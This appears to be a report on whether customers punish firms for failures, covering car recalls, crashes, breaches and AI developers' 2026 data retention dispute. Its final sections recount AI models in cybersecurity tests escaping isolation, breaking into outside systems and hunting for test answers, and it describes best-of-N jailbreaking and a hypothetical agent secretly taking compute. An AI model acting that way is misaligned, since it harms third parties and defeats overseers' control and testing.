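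Bromiley and Marcus also asked whether it could pay to sell a defective car. They used the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank, as the model for a company that has to recall 1.5 million vehicles. All the figures are in 1981 dollars:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selling the defective car, after legal costs | $5.3 million | $21.0 million |
| Cost of a recall, without lost sales | $32.8 million | $52.8 million |
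| Lost sales, including bonuses to dealers | $1.0 million | $98.0 million |

The low estimate of lost sales assumes that sales fell by 5% for one month, as an earlier study found after recalls. The high estimate counts 33,000 fewer Pintos sold in the following year and $65 million that Ford spent on bonuses for dealers who sold them. The cost of the buyers' reaction is the least certain number in the calculation, making up 3% of the recall's total cost under the low estimate and 65% under the high one.

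With the smallest gain and the most expensive recall, selling the defective car is profitable only if the chance of a recall is below about 3.5%. With the largest gain and the cheapest recall, it is profitable if the chance is below about 62%. Bromiley and Marcus calculate that if no authority could force a recall, the company would profit from selling the car even after paying the victims who sued.

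Jovanovic reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which buyers learn how careful a firm is only from its recalls. After a recall the firm has to lower its price, which then recovers until the next defect. He estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of firms in the transport equipment industry between 1978 and 2007. That was too little to make firms take efficient care, so he proposes a heavy tax on recalls and a steady subsidy for producers. The model uses Jarrell and Peltzman's disputed multiple as an input. If the true multiple is lower, reputation is probably worth less than 8.3%, and the case for the tax is stronger.

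*The Liability of Good Reputation* studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly regarded carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than others. The penalty was smaller when buyers had few substitutes of equal reputation. A developer that advertises its carefulness may therefore lose more from a failure than a rival that makes no such claim, provided that customers see a better alternative.

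### Airlines and aircraft makers

Air crashes come closer to a fair test, because the same accident can hurt both an airline, which sells to passengers, and an aircraft maker, which sells to airlines.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, sorted crashes by cause. Airlines that were at fault lost market value, and the others did not. If passengers had avoided any airline in the news for a crash, both groups should have lost value. The result suggests that customers and investors can tell a careless firm from an unlucky one, at least when investigators publish the cause. However, airlines at fault also face higher insurance premiums and larger legal claims, so lost passengers explain only part of the difference.

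Airlines' share prices fall modestly after a major crash. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) describes a study of 138 accidents involving US airlines from 1962 to 2003. The airline's share price fell by around 2.8% on the first full business day after a major crash. American Airlines' shares fell by a similar amount after one of its flights collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. The fall tends to be steeper when more people die.

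Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that manufacturers' stocks had an abnormal return of nearly −0.5% after a typical accident, and that returns differed strikingly depending on whether the manufacturer might be to blame. Using an older sample, Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He could not attribute all of the loss to regulation and lawsuits, so some of it may reflect the risk that airlines would buy a different aircraft next time.

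The 2.8% fall for airlines is more than five times the 0.5% fall for aircraft makers, but the two figures are hard to compare. Most accidents aren't the manufacturer's fault, so the 0.5% includes many cases in which its customers had learned nothing bad about it. The companies also differ greatly in size. A 2.8% fall would be $140 million for an airline worth $5 billion, while a 0.5% fall would be $500 million for an aircraft maker worth $100 billion. The studies cover different years as well. Fault matters to both passengers and airlines, and there is no sign that airlines are more forgiving.

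Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that these falls in share price make airlines safer. They found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to investors' use of airline stocks as short-term investments. A manager who believes that the price will soon recover has little reason to spend more on maintenance after a fall.

### Stolen data and the Volkswagen scandal

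Data breaches are useful for comparing different kinds of firms because hackers attack every kind. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that when an attack exposed people's financial information, shareholders lost much more than the firm's out-of-pocket costs. The earlier working paper, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), puts the average loss at 1.1% of market value after a breach of customers' personal data. Other attacks seemed to have little impact.

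After data breaches, sales growth slowed at large firms and at retailers. Shoppers who no longer trust a store with their card details can easily switch to another, which may explain the slowdown at retailers. At Equifax, by contrast, the people whose records hackers stole were not the ones buying credit reports. The slowdown at retailers supports the idea that consumers punish a firm when they are both its customers and its victims, but the 1.1% loss in firm value is still a small penalty, equal to $11 million for a firm worth $1 billion.

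After the attacks, the firms cut chief executives' bonuses, gave them less incentive to take risks and strengthened their risk management. Few other studies in this field go on to show that firms became more careful. But regulators and lawyers may also have pushed for these changes, so customers were not necessarily the reason.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal had much larger effects on sales, including sales by companies that had nothing to do with it. In September 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during official emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered the value consumers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced those firms' annual sales by 34.6%. The method compares German carmakers with others,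 so anything else that hurt German brands in the same period would inflate the estimates, but even a much smaller effect would be remarkable for firms linked to the scandal only by nationality.

Volkswagen deceived its own buyers, in addition to harming everyone who breathed the extra pollution. The buyers had paid for a clean diesel and now owned a car that broke the law and had lost resale value. Someone shopping for a new car also had good reason to wonder what else a manufacturer might be hiding. The scandal is therefore not a clear exception to the finding that customers ignore harm to strangers.

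This spillover fits Tirole's account of shared reputations, but it doesn't always happen. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* reports that rivals' shares rose briefly when a competitor announced a recall. Buyers probably see a faulty brake as one company's mistake, whereas several companies had sold their products on the same promise of "German engineering." AI developers use similar methods and make similar assurances, so a serious failure at one could hurt its rivals, but it could also help them.

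### ChatGPT, Claude and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, consumers reacted within a day to decisions by two AI developers, although neither company's product had failed. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295%, according to the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower, and US downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude reached the top of the free chart in Apple's US app store.

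A 295% rise means nearly four times as many removals as the day before. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so on this one. Deleting the app doesn't close the account, and anyone could still use ChatGPT in a browser.

The shift caused no lasting drop in ChatGPT's total users. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users just before the controversy, and by August there were more than a billion. Some of the people who left may never have come back, but new users more than replaced them. Claude probably kept part of its gain, though it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the dispute, because Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier the same month.

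OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added terms against the domestic surveillance of Americans. Some AI workers, including OpenAI's own, had also objected, so the app removals were not the only pressure. Still, a company may give in to a backlash before it knows whether the backlash will fade.

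This was a reaction to politics, so we can learn little from it about how consumers would respond to a safety failure. People already had views on surveillance and the government. They could understand the dispute from a headline and show which side they were on by installing a different free app. An evaluation that found a weakness in a model's safeguards would not give them a comparable cause to support.

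### Grok and Character.AI

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is a better test of how people respond to harmful output. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. Within a week xAI announced a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, so at least one very large institutional buyer was not deterred.

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. Yet users clearly did not leave in large numbers. The analytics firm Apptopia estimates that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. The share might have risen further without the scandal, and X's promotion of Grok to its own large audience may have helped.

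Most of the victims had not chosen to deal with xAI, and the people making the images were getting what they wanted, like the issuers who paid for lenient credit ratings. xAI would have had little reason to restrict the feature based on user demand alone, but it did so in January under pressure from governments.

Users who disapprove of an AI developer could also keep using its products. Ethical Systems, which collects research on business conduct, describes a 2015 study by Haberstroh, Orth, Hoffmann and Brunk of moral decoupling, in which consumers justify buying from a firm they consider immoral by judging its products separately from its conduct. The effect was clearest for products in which people were highly involved. People who talk to a chatbot every day may well be that involved with it.

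Character.AI seems at first to be the one AI company that its consumers drove into bankruptcy. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026 and announced its bankruptcy that October.

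The timing doesn't fit a mass departure of angry users very well. In 2025, months after the first lawsuit, Character.AI still reported about 20 million users a month. It expected annualized revenue of around $50 million by the end of that year, or about $2.50 a year per user. A company that runs expensive models on so little income is fragile even without a scandal. Character.AI's founders had also left for Google in August 2024, before the first lawsuit.

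The company most clearly lost teenage users, whom it shut out because legal and political pressure had made keeping them too risky. The lawsuits also brought lawyers' fees and settlements that a richer company could have absorbed. Weak revenue and legal trouble explain much of the bankruptcy, though other users may well have left by choice, and bad publicity can put off people who would otherwise have joined.

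The direct customers were slow to protect themselves, possibly because the harm was hard for them to notice. A teenager attached to a chatbot may not recognise that it is doing harm, and a parent who would recognise it may not know about the conversations. A company whose coding agent deletes a database, by contrast, finds out the same day.

### How the reactions compare

Consumers react faster. ChatGPT's users reacted overnight, while ChuoAoyama's clients took months. Business customers seem to stay away longer when they do react. Car sales dipped for a month after a recall, but the cuts by American importers and the fall in sales at fraudulent Chinese firms lasted for years. The offences were different, so the gap in duration may partly reflect how serious they were.

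The most similar failures are probably CrowdStrike's outage and retailers' losses of card details, which both hurt the firm's own customers without making the product permanently worse. CrowdStrike's gross retention fell by about one percentage point after the outage, and the retailers' sales grew more slowly after the losses. Neither group of customers left in large numbers, and the comparison does not suggest that shoppers were much harsher than corporate technology departments.

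An AI developer also loses little revenue when a consumer leaves, because most consumers pay it nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers among its 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in 18. If 1% of all users left for good, 9 million people would go, enough for weeks of news coverage. If subscribers were as likely to leave as other users, 500,000 of them would go, and at $20 a month each OpenAI would lose $120 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic's five largest customers bring in an average of more than $2 billion each per year.

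The calculation leaves some things out. People who care enough to leave may be heavier users and more likely to pay. Free users who leave might have subscribed later and would have seen advertisements in the meantime, though the developer also saves the cost of answering their questions. Even if the true loss were five times the estimate, it would be less than a third of what Anthropic would lose if an average customer among its top five left.

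## What do business buyers want from an AI supplier, and how easily can they leave?

Business buyers choose an AI supplier mostly for its models' capabilities, their price and how well it protects the buyer's own data. Many pay more than one supplier and can send new work to any of them, though moving an established system takes much longer. In 2026 some of Anthropic's customers used their ability to take work elsewhere to resist a safety measure that would partly have protected other people.

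### What buyers say and what they pay for

Much of the survey evidence comes from investors in the AI suppliers. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when choosing a model. To a chief information officer, "security" normally means keeping the company's own data and systems safe, so the answer probably doesn't reflect concern that a model might help a stranger build a weapon.

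*2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on companies' use of AI, sums up the pattern in spending as "money follows capability". Anthropic's share of what companies spend on API access rose from 40% to 55% in a year, and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Open models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 19% of use but only 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an obvious interest in people believing that Anthropic is winning on merit, and spending figures alone can't show why a customer chose one model over another.

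Ramp's data suggest that businesses will pay only so much for a more capable model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls Claude Fable 5 the most capable model of the summer of 2026, yet a month after its release it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses had begun to set cheaper models as the default for all their staff. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%.

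Cost worries go beyond Ramp's clients. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, described by Axios, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey did not measure choice of supplier, but disappointing returns give a finance director a strong reason to look for a cheaper model.

Buyers' other big concern is their own data. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some executives fear their "secret sauce" will leak to competitors, or that the AI developers will learn enough to compete with them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they don't train models on business customers' data. Two of the loudest warnings came from the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, which sell alternatives to buying directly from an AI developer.

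Buyers also want a service that stays available and a supplier that will share the legal risk, for example by covering copyright claims. But availability has limits as a selling point. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* lists Anthropic's declining service, caused by a shortage of computing power, as a threat to its lead, yet the company had quadrupled its share of business customers over the previous year.

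| What the buyer wants | Whom it mainly protects | Does it also protect strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| A capable, affordable model | The buyer | No |
| Privacy for its data | The buyer and its clients | Sometimes, but it can hide misuse |
| A reliable service | The buyer and its users | Yes, if the same fault could hurt outsiders |
| Legal cover | The buyer | Only if it makes the developer more careful |
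| A low risk of catastrophe | Everyone | Yes |

None of the figures above separates the last row from the others, so they show only that large shifts in spending have other plausible explanations. They don't prove that buyers are indifferent to catastrophic risk.

### Is safety a selling point?

Anthropic has long argued that safety is good for business customers. In an information sheet for companies, it warns that an advanced model might hide its intentions, withhold critical information or mislead the people operating it. Anthropic also presents Claude's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) as a benefit to the buyer.

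That argument is sound for many failures. If a prankster can trick a shop's chatbot into swearing at customers, the shop has a selfish reason to pay for a model that is harder to trick.

Reputational discipline is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because a buyer that switches suppliers to reduce them gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Even a buyer that cared deeply about humanity might not choose its supplier this way. Suppose one developer does excellent safety research and publishes it for every rival to use. The buyer then gets the same protection whichever developer it pays, and it could reduce the risk more by funding such research than by switching suppliers.

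Ordinary and catastrophic failures can have the same cause. For example, an agent might secretly use some of its customer's computing power for a task nobody gave it. The customer loses money and gets slower service, so it will want a model that doesn't do this. The same behavior in a much more capable model could be disastrous, so a developer that trains it away to please customers may make everyone safer.

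How far this helps depends on whether the developer fixes the cause of the problem or only the part customers notice. Teaching the agent only to stay within the customer's budget will satisfy the customer, but the agent might still take computing power from somewhere else. Some dangers also don't show up as faults in everyday use. For example, a model that gives a terrorist accurate advice on growing a virus is working as well as one that helps a vaccine laboratory.

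### What it takes to switch

The first step in changing supplier can be very quick. If a company accesses models through a routing platform, which offers many models through one interface, an engineer can send requests to a different model by changing a line of settings. Only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI in Ramp's data use such platforms, but cloud providers offer something similar, and larger companies often build their own.

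Then the company has to find out whether the new model does the job. Engineers have usually adjusted their prompts to suit the old model, and the new one may format its answers differently or refuse different requests. Agents need the most testing because errors accumulate over many steps, so a difference too small to notice in a chat can make an automated process much less reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is about 67%.

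The security review comes next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that when a business lets another company hold sensitive data, it may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. It must also meet its internal rules for storing and auditing the data. The review is shorter if the new model is available from a cloud provider the business already uses.

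Cloud contracts can also make it harder for a customer to leave. Companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount, and models bought through that provider can count towards the minimum. A company with $2 million left to spend at Amazon has a good reason to choose among the models Amazon sells. It can easily move between those models, but leaving for one that Amazon doesn't offer would be expensive.

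Last, staff have to change their habits. A programmer who has spent a year learning when to trust one coding tool will be slower with another for a while, and may keep using the old one.

Suppose switching costs a company $250,000, and it spends $1 million a year on AI. If a rival's model is 30% cheaper, switching pays for itself in ten months. If the only gain is avoiding a safety problem that would cost the company an expected $50,000 a year, switching takes five years to pay for itself. Few buyers plan that far ahead. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

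A company starting a new project has to write prompts, run tests and train staff whichever supplier it picks, so choosing a different one adds little work. A customer that has lost confidence in a developer may therefore keep its existing systems as they are and build the next one with another supplier.

### Using several suppliers

Many businesses have already done most of this work for a second supplier. In July 2026, 43.5% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that nearly 56% paid for any AI. Since the first two figures add to 83%, at least 27% of businesses must have paid both companies, which is nearly half of those that paid for AI.

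The data cover more than 70,000 US businesses but over-represent technology firms and miss large groups that use other payment systems. Paying two suppliers doesn't mean that either could take over the other's work. For example, a company might use Claude for programming and give its marketing team ChatGPT.

Large customers can also build their own replacement. The information company Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to its own model, according to Fortune (2026). Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has since built its own model on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Harvey's model outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Both companies switched for performance and price. Anthropic can't monitor the work they moved, because a developer can't see what people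 do with a model they run themselves.

But running an open model takes skill, and Forlini notes that it may mean giving up the best performance in areas such as coding. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, demand for cheaper models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How fast spending follows a new model

Spending can shift within weeks of a model's release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. That figure includes consumer revenue, so it doesn't show how much business spending changed. The release of GPT-5 a year earlier had a milder effect. Kharazian found in *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* that the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.5 percentage points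 that month, to 35%.

Businesses that change models may mostly stay with the same supplier. In Menlo's 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 11% had changed supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Companies also add suppliers without dropping any. Anthropic quadrupled its share of businesses in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI's share barely changed.

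So customers can punish a developer quickly without formally leaving. But easy switching pushes developers toward whatever customers want. It presses them to make agents more reliable if customers care about that, and it also lets a rival quickly win business by dropping a safeguard customers dislike.

### The dispute over data retention

Many companies that handle confidential material buy AI on a promise of zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, especially against misuse in hacking and biology.

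From 9 June, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, customers that had zero retention had to let the company or their cloud provider keep prompts and answers for 30 days if they wanted to use the new models. The rule did not affect older models or customers whose data Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing.

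Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. One method, best-of-N jailbreaking, rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If each version has a 1 in 500 chance, an attacker who tries 500 versions has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping requests for a month makes it possible to link these attempts and detect the attack, which a filter that checks each request and then discards it can't do.

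#### Who required it

Anthropic chose the data retention rule itself, writing on its help page that "we are requiring limited data retention and review". In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" and said it posed real risks to the company's business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

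Begeek's account of findings by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian instead attributes the rule to regulators. Begeek may have confused the rule with a separate dispute. On 12 June, three days after the rule took effect, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the same two models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department attached conditions to the withdrawal, but these can't explain the rule, which was already in force.

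#### Why customers objected

Some customers reacted angrily. An adviser on AI adoption whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many had an "almost allergic reaction". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

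Microsoft was among the large companies that reacted to the rule. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* points out that Microsoft employees routinely handle unreleased financial results, product plans and clients' confidential information.

When a law firm or hospital refuses to let a supplier store its files, it is protecting its clients or patients as well as itself. According to Anthropic, most of the companies it consulted understood why retaining data helped security, but many, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model that required it.

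It is difficult to tell how many sales were lost because of the retention rule. Fable 5's uptake was weak, but Ramp attributed this to the price, while Begeek reports that Kharazian blamed both the price and the rule. The rule affected only customers with zero retention, who are probably rare among the small firms in Ramp's data.

#### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep zero data retention for eligible business customers, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software would look for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests, and OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

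OpenAI's promise was weaker than it sounded. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Customers that use the new system must also keep the data in storage they set up themselves.

The day after OpenAI's post, an Anthropic employee confirmed on X that the company was preparing something similar. According to The Stack, he said the system was built with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

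| | Where the data sits | Who handles a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | OpenAI, from a label without the content, and the customer |

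Customers' objections came before OpenAI's offer, since a design that had involved more than 100 customers must have been under way before 19 August. The offer probably made it riskier for Anthropic to keep them waiting, but it doesn't fully explain the change. The customers who shaped the new system were also unusual. They included every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes them as "a self-selected group of large buyers".

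Those banks show that business customers can organise when they want something. Eight members of a group that works on risks to the financial system helped Anthropic decide who would hold the data and its encryption keys, and when a person could look at the data. In principle, the same banks could jointly demand better protection against catastrophic misuse. They would share the cost, although most of the benefit would go to people outside the group.

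#### Did the change make anyone less safe?

Anthropic may have been less able to catch the most sophisticated misuse, at least for a while. It had argued that checking each request separately and then discarding it was not enough to catch such misuse. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 on those terms until the new system reached them, which took nearly three months for some. The risk may have been small, because an attack is unlikely to start at a large bank. But thieves can steal a bank's login details, and Anthropic had named stolen credentials as one of the things it needed the data to detect.

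The finished system may keep most of the protection. Software still examines a moving window of requests for signs of hacking, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. The customer has good reason to act on a warning that a thief is using an employee's account, but sending warnings to the customer's own staff is useless if the customer is the culprit. So it matters which customers are eligible and what Anthropic can do if one ignores a warning.

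Outsiders can't yet judge either company's system very well. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out in August that software must still read the data to scan it, even if no employee can read it. At that time, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a request.

Anthropic's customers pushed it towards a design that was better for them and may turn out to be nearly as good for everyone else. But they pushed because of the burden on themselves. If no such design had existed, Anthropic would have had to choose between losing business and weakening its monitoring, while a rival advertised that it didn't require the same sacrifice from customers.

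### What enforcement can cost

Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue to rule-breaking customers. Stricter enforcement could put roughly that share at risk, which comes to about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) stresses that Anthropic didn't estimate how much of the flagged customers' business it would lose, or when. Some of these customers might stop breaking the rules and stay, and others might be banned and return under a different name. The 5% to 7% figure also leaves out rule-breakers that Anthropic hasn't found and honest customers who might leave because stricter checks get in their way.

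If Anthropic lost customers who bring in $2 billion in revenue, its profit would fall by less than $2 billion, because it would no longer have to run its models for them. The saving could be large, because Anthropic buys extra computing capacity at higher short-term prices when demand exceeds what it has arranged in advance. With fewer customers, it could buy less of this most expensive capacity.

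Anthropic's incentive to enforce its rules depends partly on which rule a customer is breaking. A competitor that copies Claude by collecting its answers threatens Anthropic's future sales, so banning that competitor can pay off even if it spends heavily on Claude. Anthropic has less financial incentive to ban a fraudster who uses Claude to write convincing scam emails, because the fraudster pays for every token and the victims are not Anthropic's customers.

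## Have AI developers lost business customers after safety failures?

There is little sign that AI developers have lost business customers after safety failures. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within nine days of each other that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. By October, slightly more US businesses were paying each company than in July. Some business customers pulled back from Anthropic earlier in 2026, but they did so because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, not because a model had failed.

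| Made public | What happened | Who was hurt | What business customers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler in public posts | Strangers | xAI announced a US Defense Department contract within a week |
| November 2025 | Attackers used Claude in a large hacking operation | Strangers | More of them paid Anthropic, which made a record monthly gain in February 2026 |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Nobody, since no product had failed | At least one partner switched, and others paused or cut contracts |
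| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face | Strangers | No visible fall in the number paying |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations | Strangers | Growth in the number paying paused for two months, then resumed |
| November 2026 | Account data leaked from Claude Enterprise in South Korea | Business customers | Checked their systems and waited for news |

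### The July breaches

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers so that they know what safeguards the models will need. The tests should run on machines that can't reach the outside world, but in 2026 some of the machines used could reach it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test.

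OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives a fuller account. The models had got around the controls meant to keep them offline and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test questions. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and broke into a third party's application on Modal, a cloud platform. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

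OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training, and tightened its isolation and monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, published their own investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He also praised its help with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

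OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left them connected to the internet. Most of the time, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

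Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs, and warned the three organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Customers would probably never have heard of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

Most customers had lost nothing and had some reason not to worry, because the tests ran without the safeguards that come with the public models, and Anthropic's ran on separate machines with no access to customer data. But the incidents involved two models that businesses could buy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the systems it was attacking as a real company's and continued. The incidents were therefore evidence of risk for any business that let either model work unattended on its own servers. The law firm Lowenstein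 Sandler told organisations that use AI agents that the two disclosures "do establish that the risk is no longer hypothetical".

### How many businesses kept paying

Ramp's monthly index is the most detailed public record of who pays the two companies. It covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

| Month of 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
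|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 40% or less |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

(The May and September shares follow from the changes that Ramp gave for June and October. The limit for OpenAI in August follows from Ramp's finding that Anthropic's lead had widened.)

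Both shares jumped by about 7 percentage points between April and May. That is odd because OpenAI's share had fallen by 2.9 points in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp may have changed its sample or method, so comparing only the months from May on is safer.

Anthropic's share grew by more than a point a month in June and July, barely moved in August and September, and grew by 1.1 points in October. This pattern could reflect a mild, temporary reaction to the breaches. But OpenAI's share rose by about a point between July and September, although its models had done more damage. Ramp also found that AI adoption as a whole slowed in August.

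Comparing the two companies can't settle much, because they made such similar admissions within nine days of each other. A customer worried by one company's breach had little reason to move to the other.

A developer's share can also rise while some of its customers leave. Anthropic's share rose by 0.3 points in August, which could have happened even if 2% of its customers in the index had stopped paying. Those departures would have lowered its share by about 0.9 points, but new customers could have added 1.2 points.

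The index also does not count how much each business spends. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If all of them stopped paying Anthropic, its share in the index would fall by at most one percentage point, but it would lose most of its revenue.

Businesses that wanted to avoid both OpenAI and Anthropic could have switched to another developer. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, gained the most in October, when the share of businesses paying it rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Most of its new customers probably added Grok to what they already bought, since Anthropic's share also rose and OpenAI's held steady. Grok would also be an odd choice for a buyer worried about safety, because it had produced sexualised images at the start of the year.

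Three named customers moved work away from Anthropic in 2026, all for commercial reasons. Thomson Reuters and Harvey wanted better performance at a lower price. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's revenue figures include the very large customers that Ramp tends to miss. Nolan reports that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. The company added $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. So growth slowed in the quarter of the breaches, but customers as a whole still spent much more than in the previous quarter.

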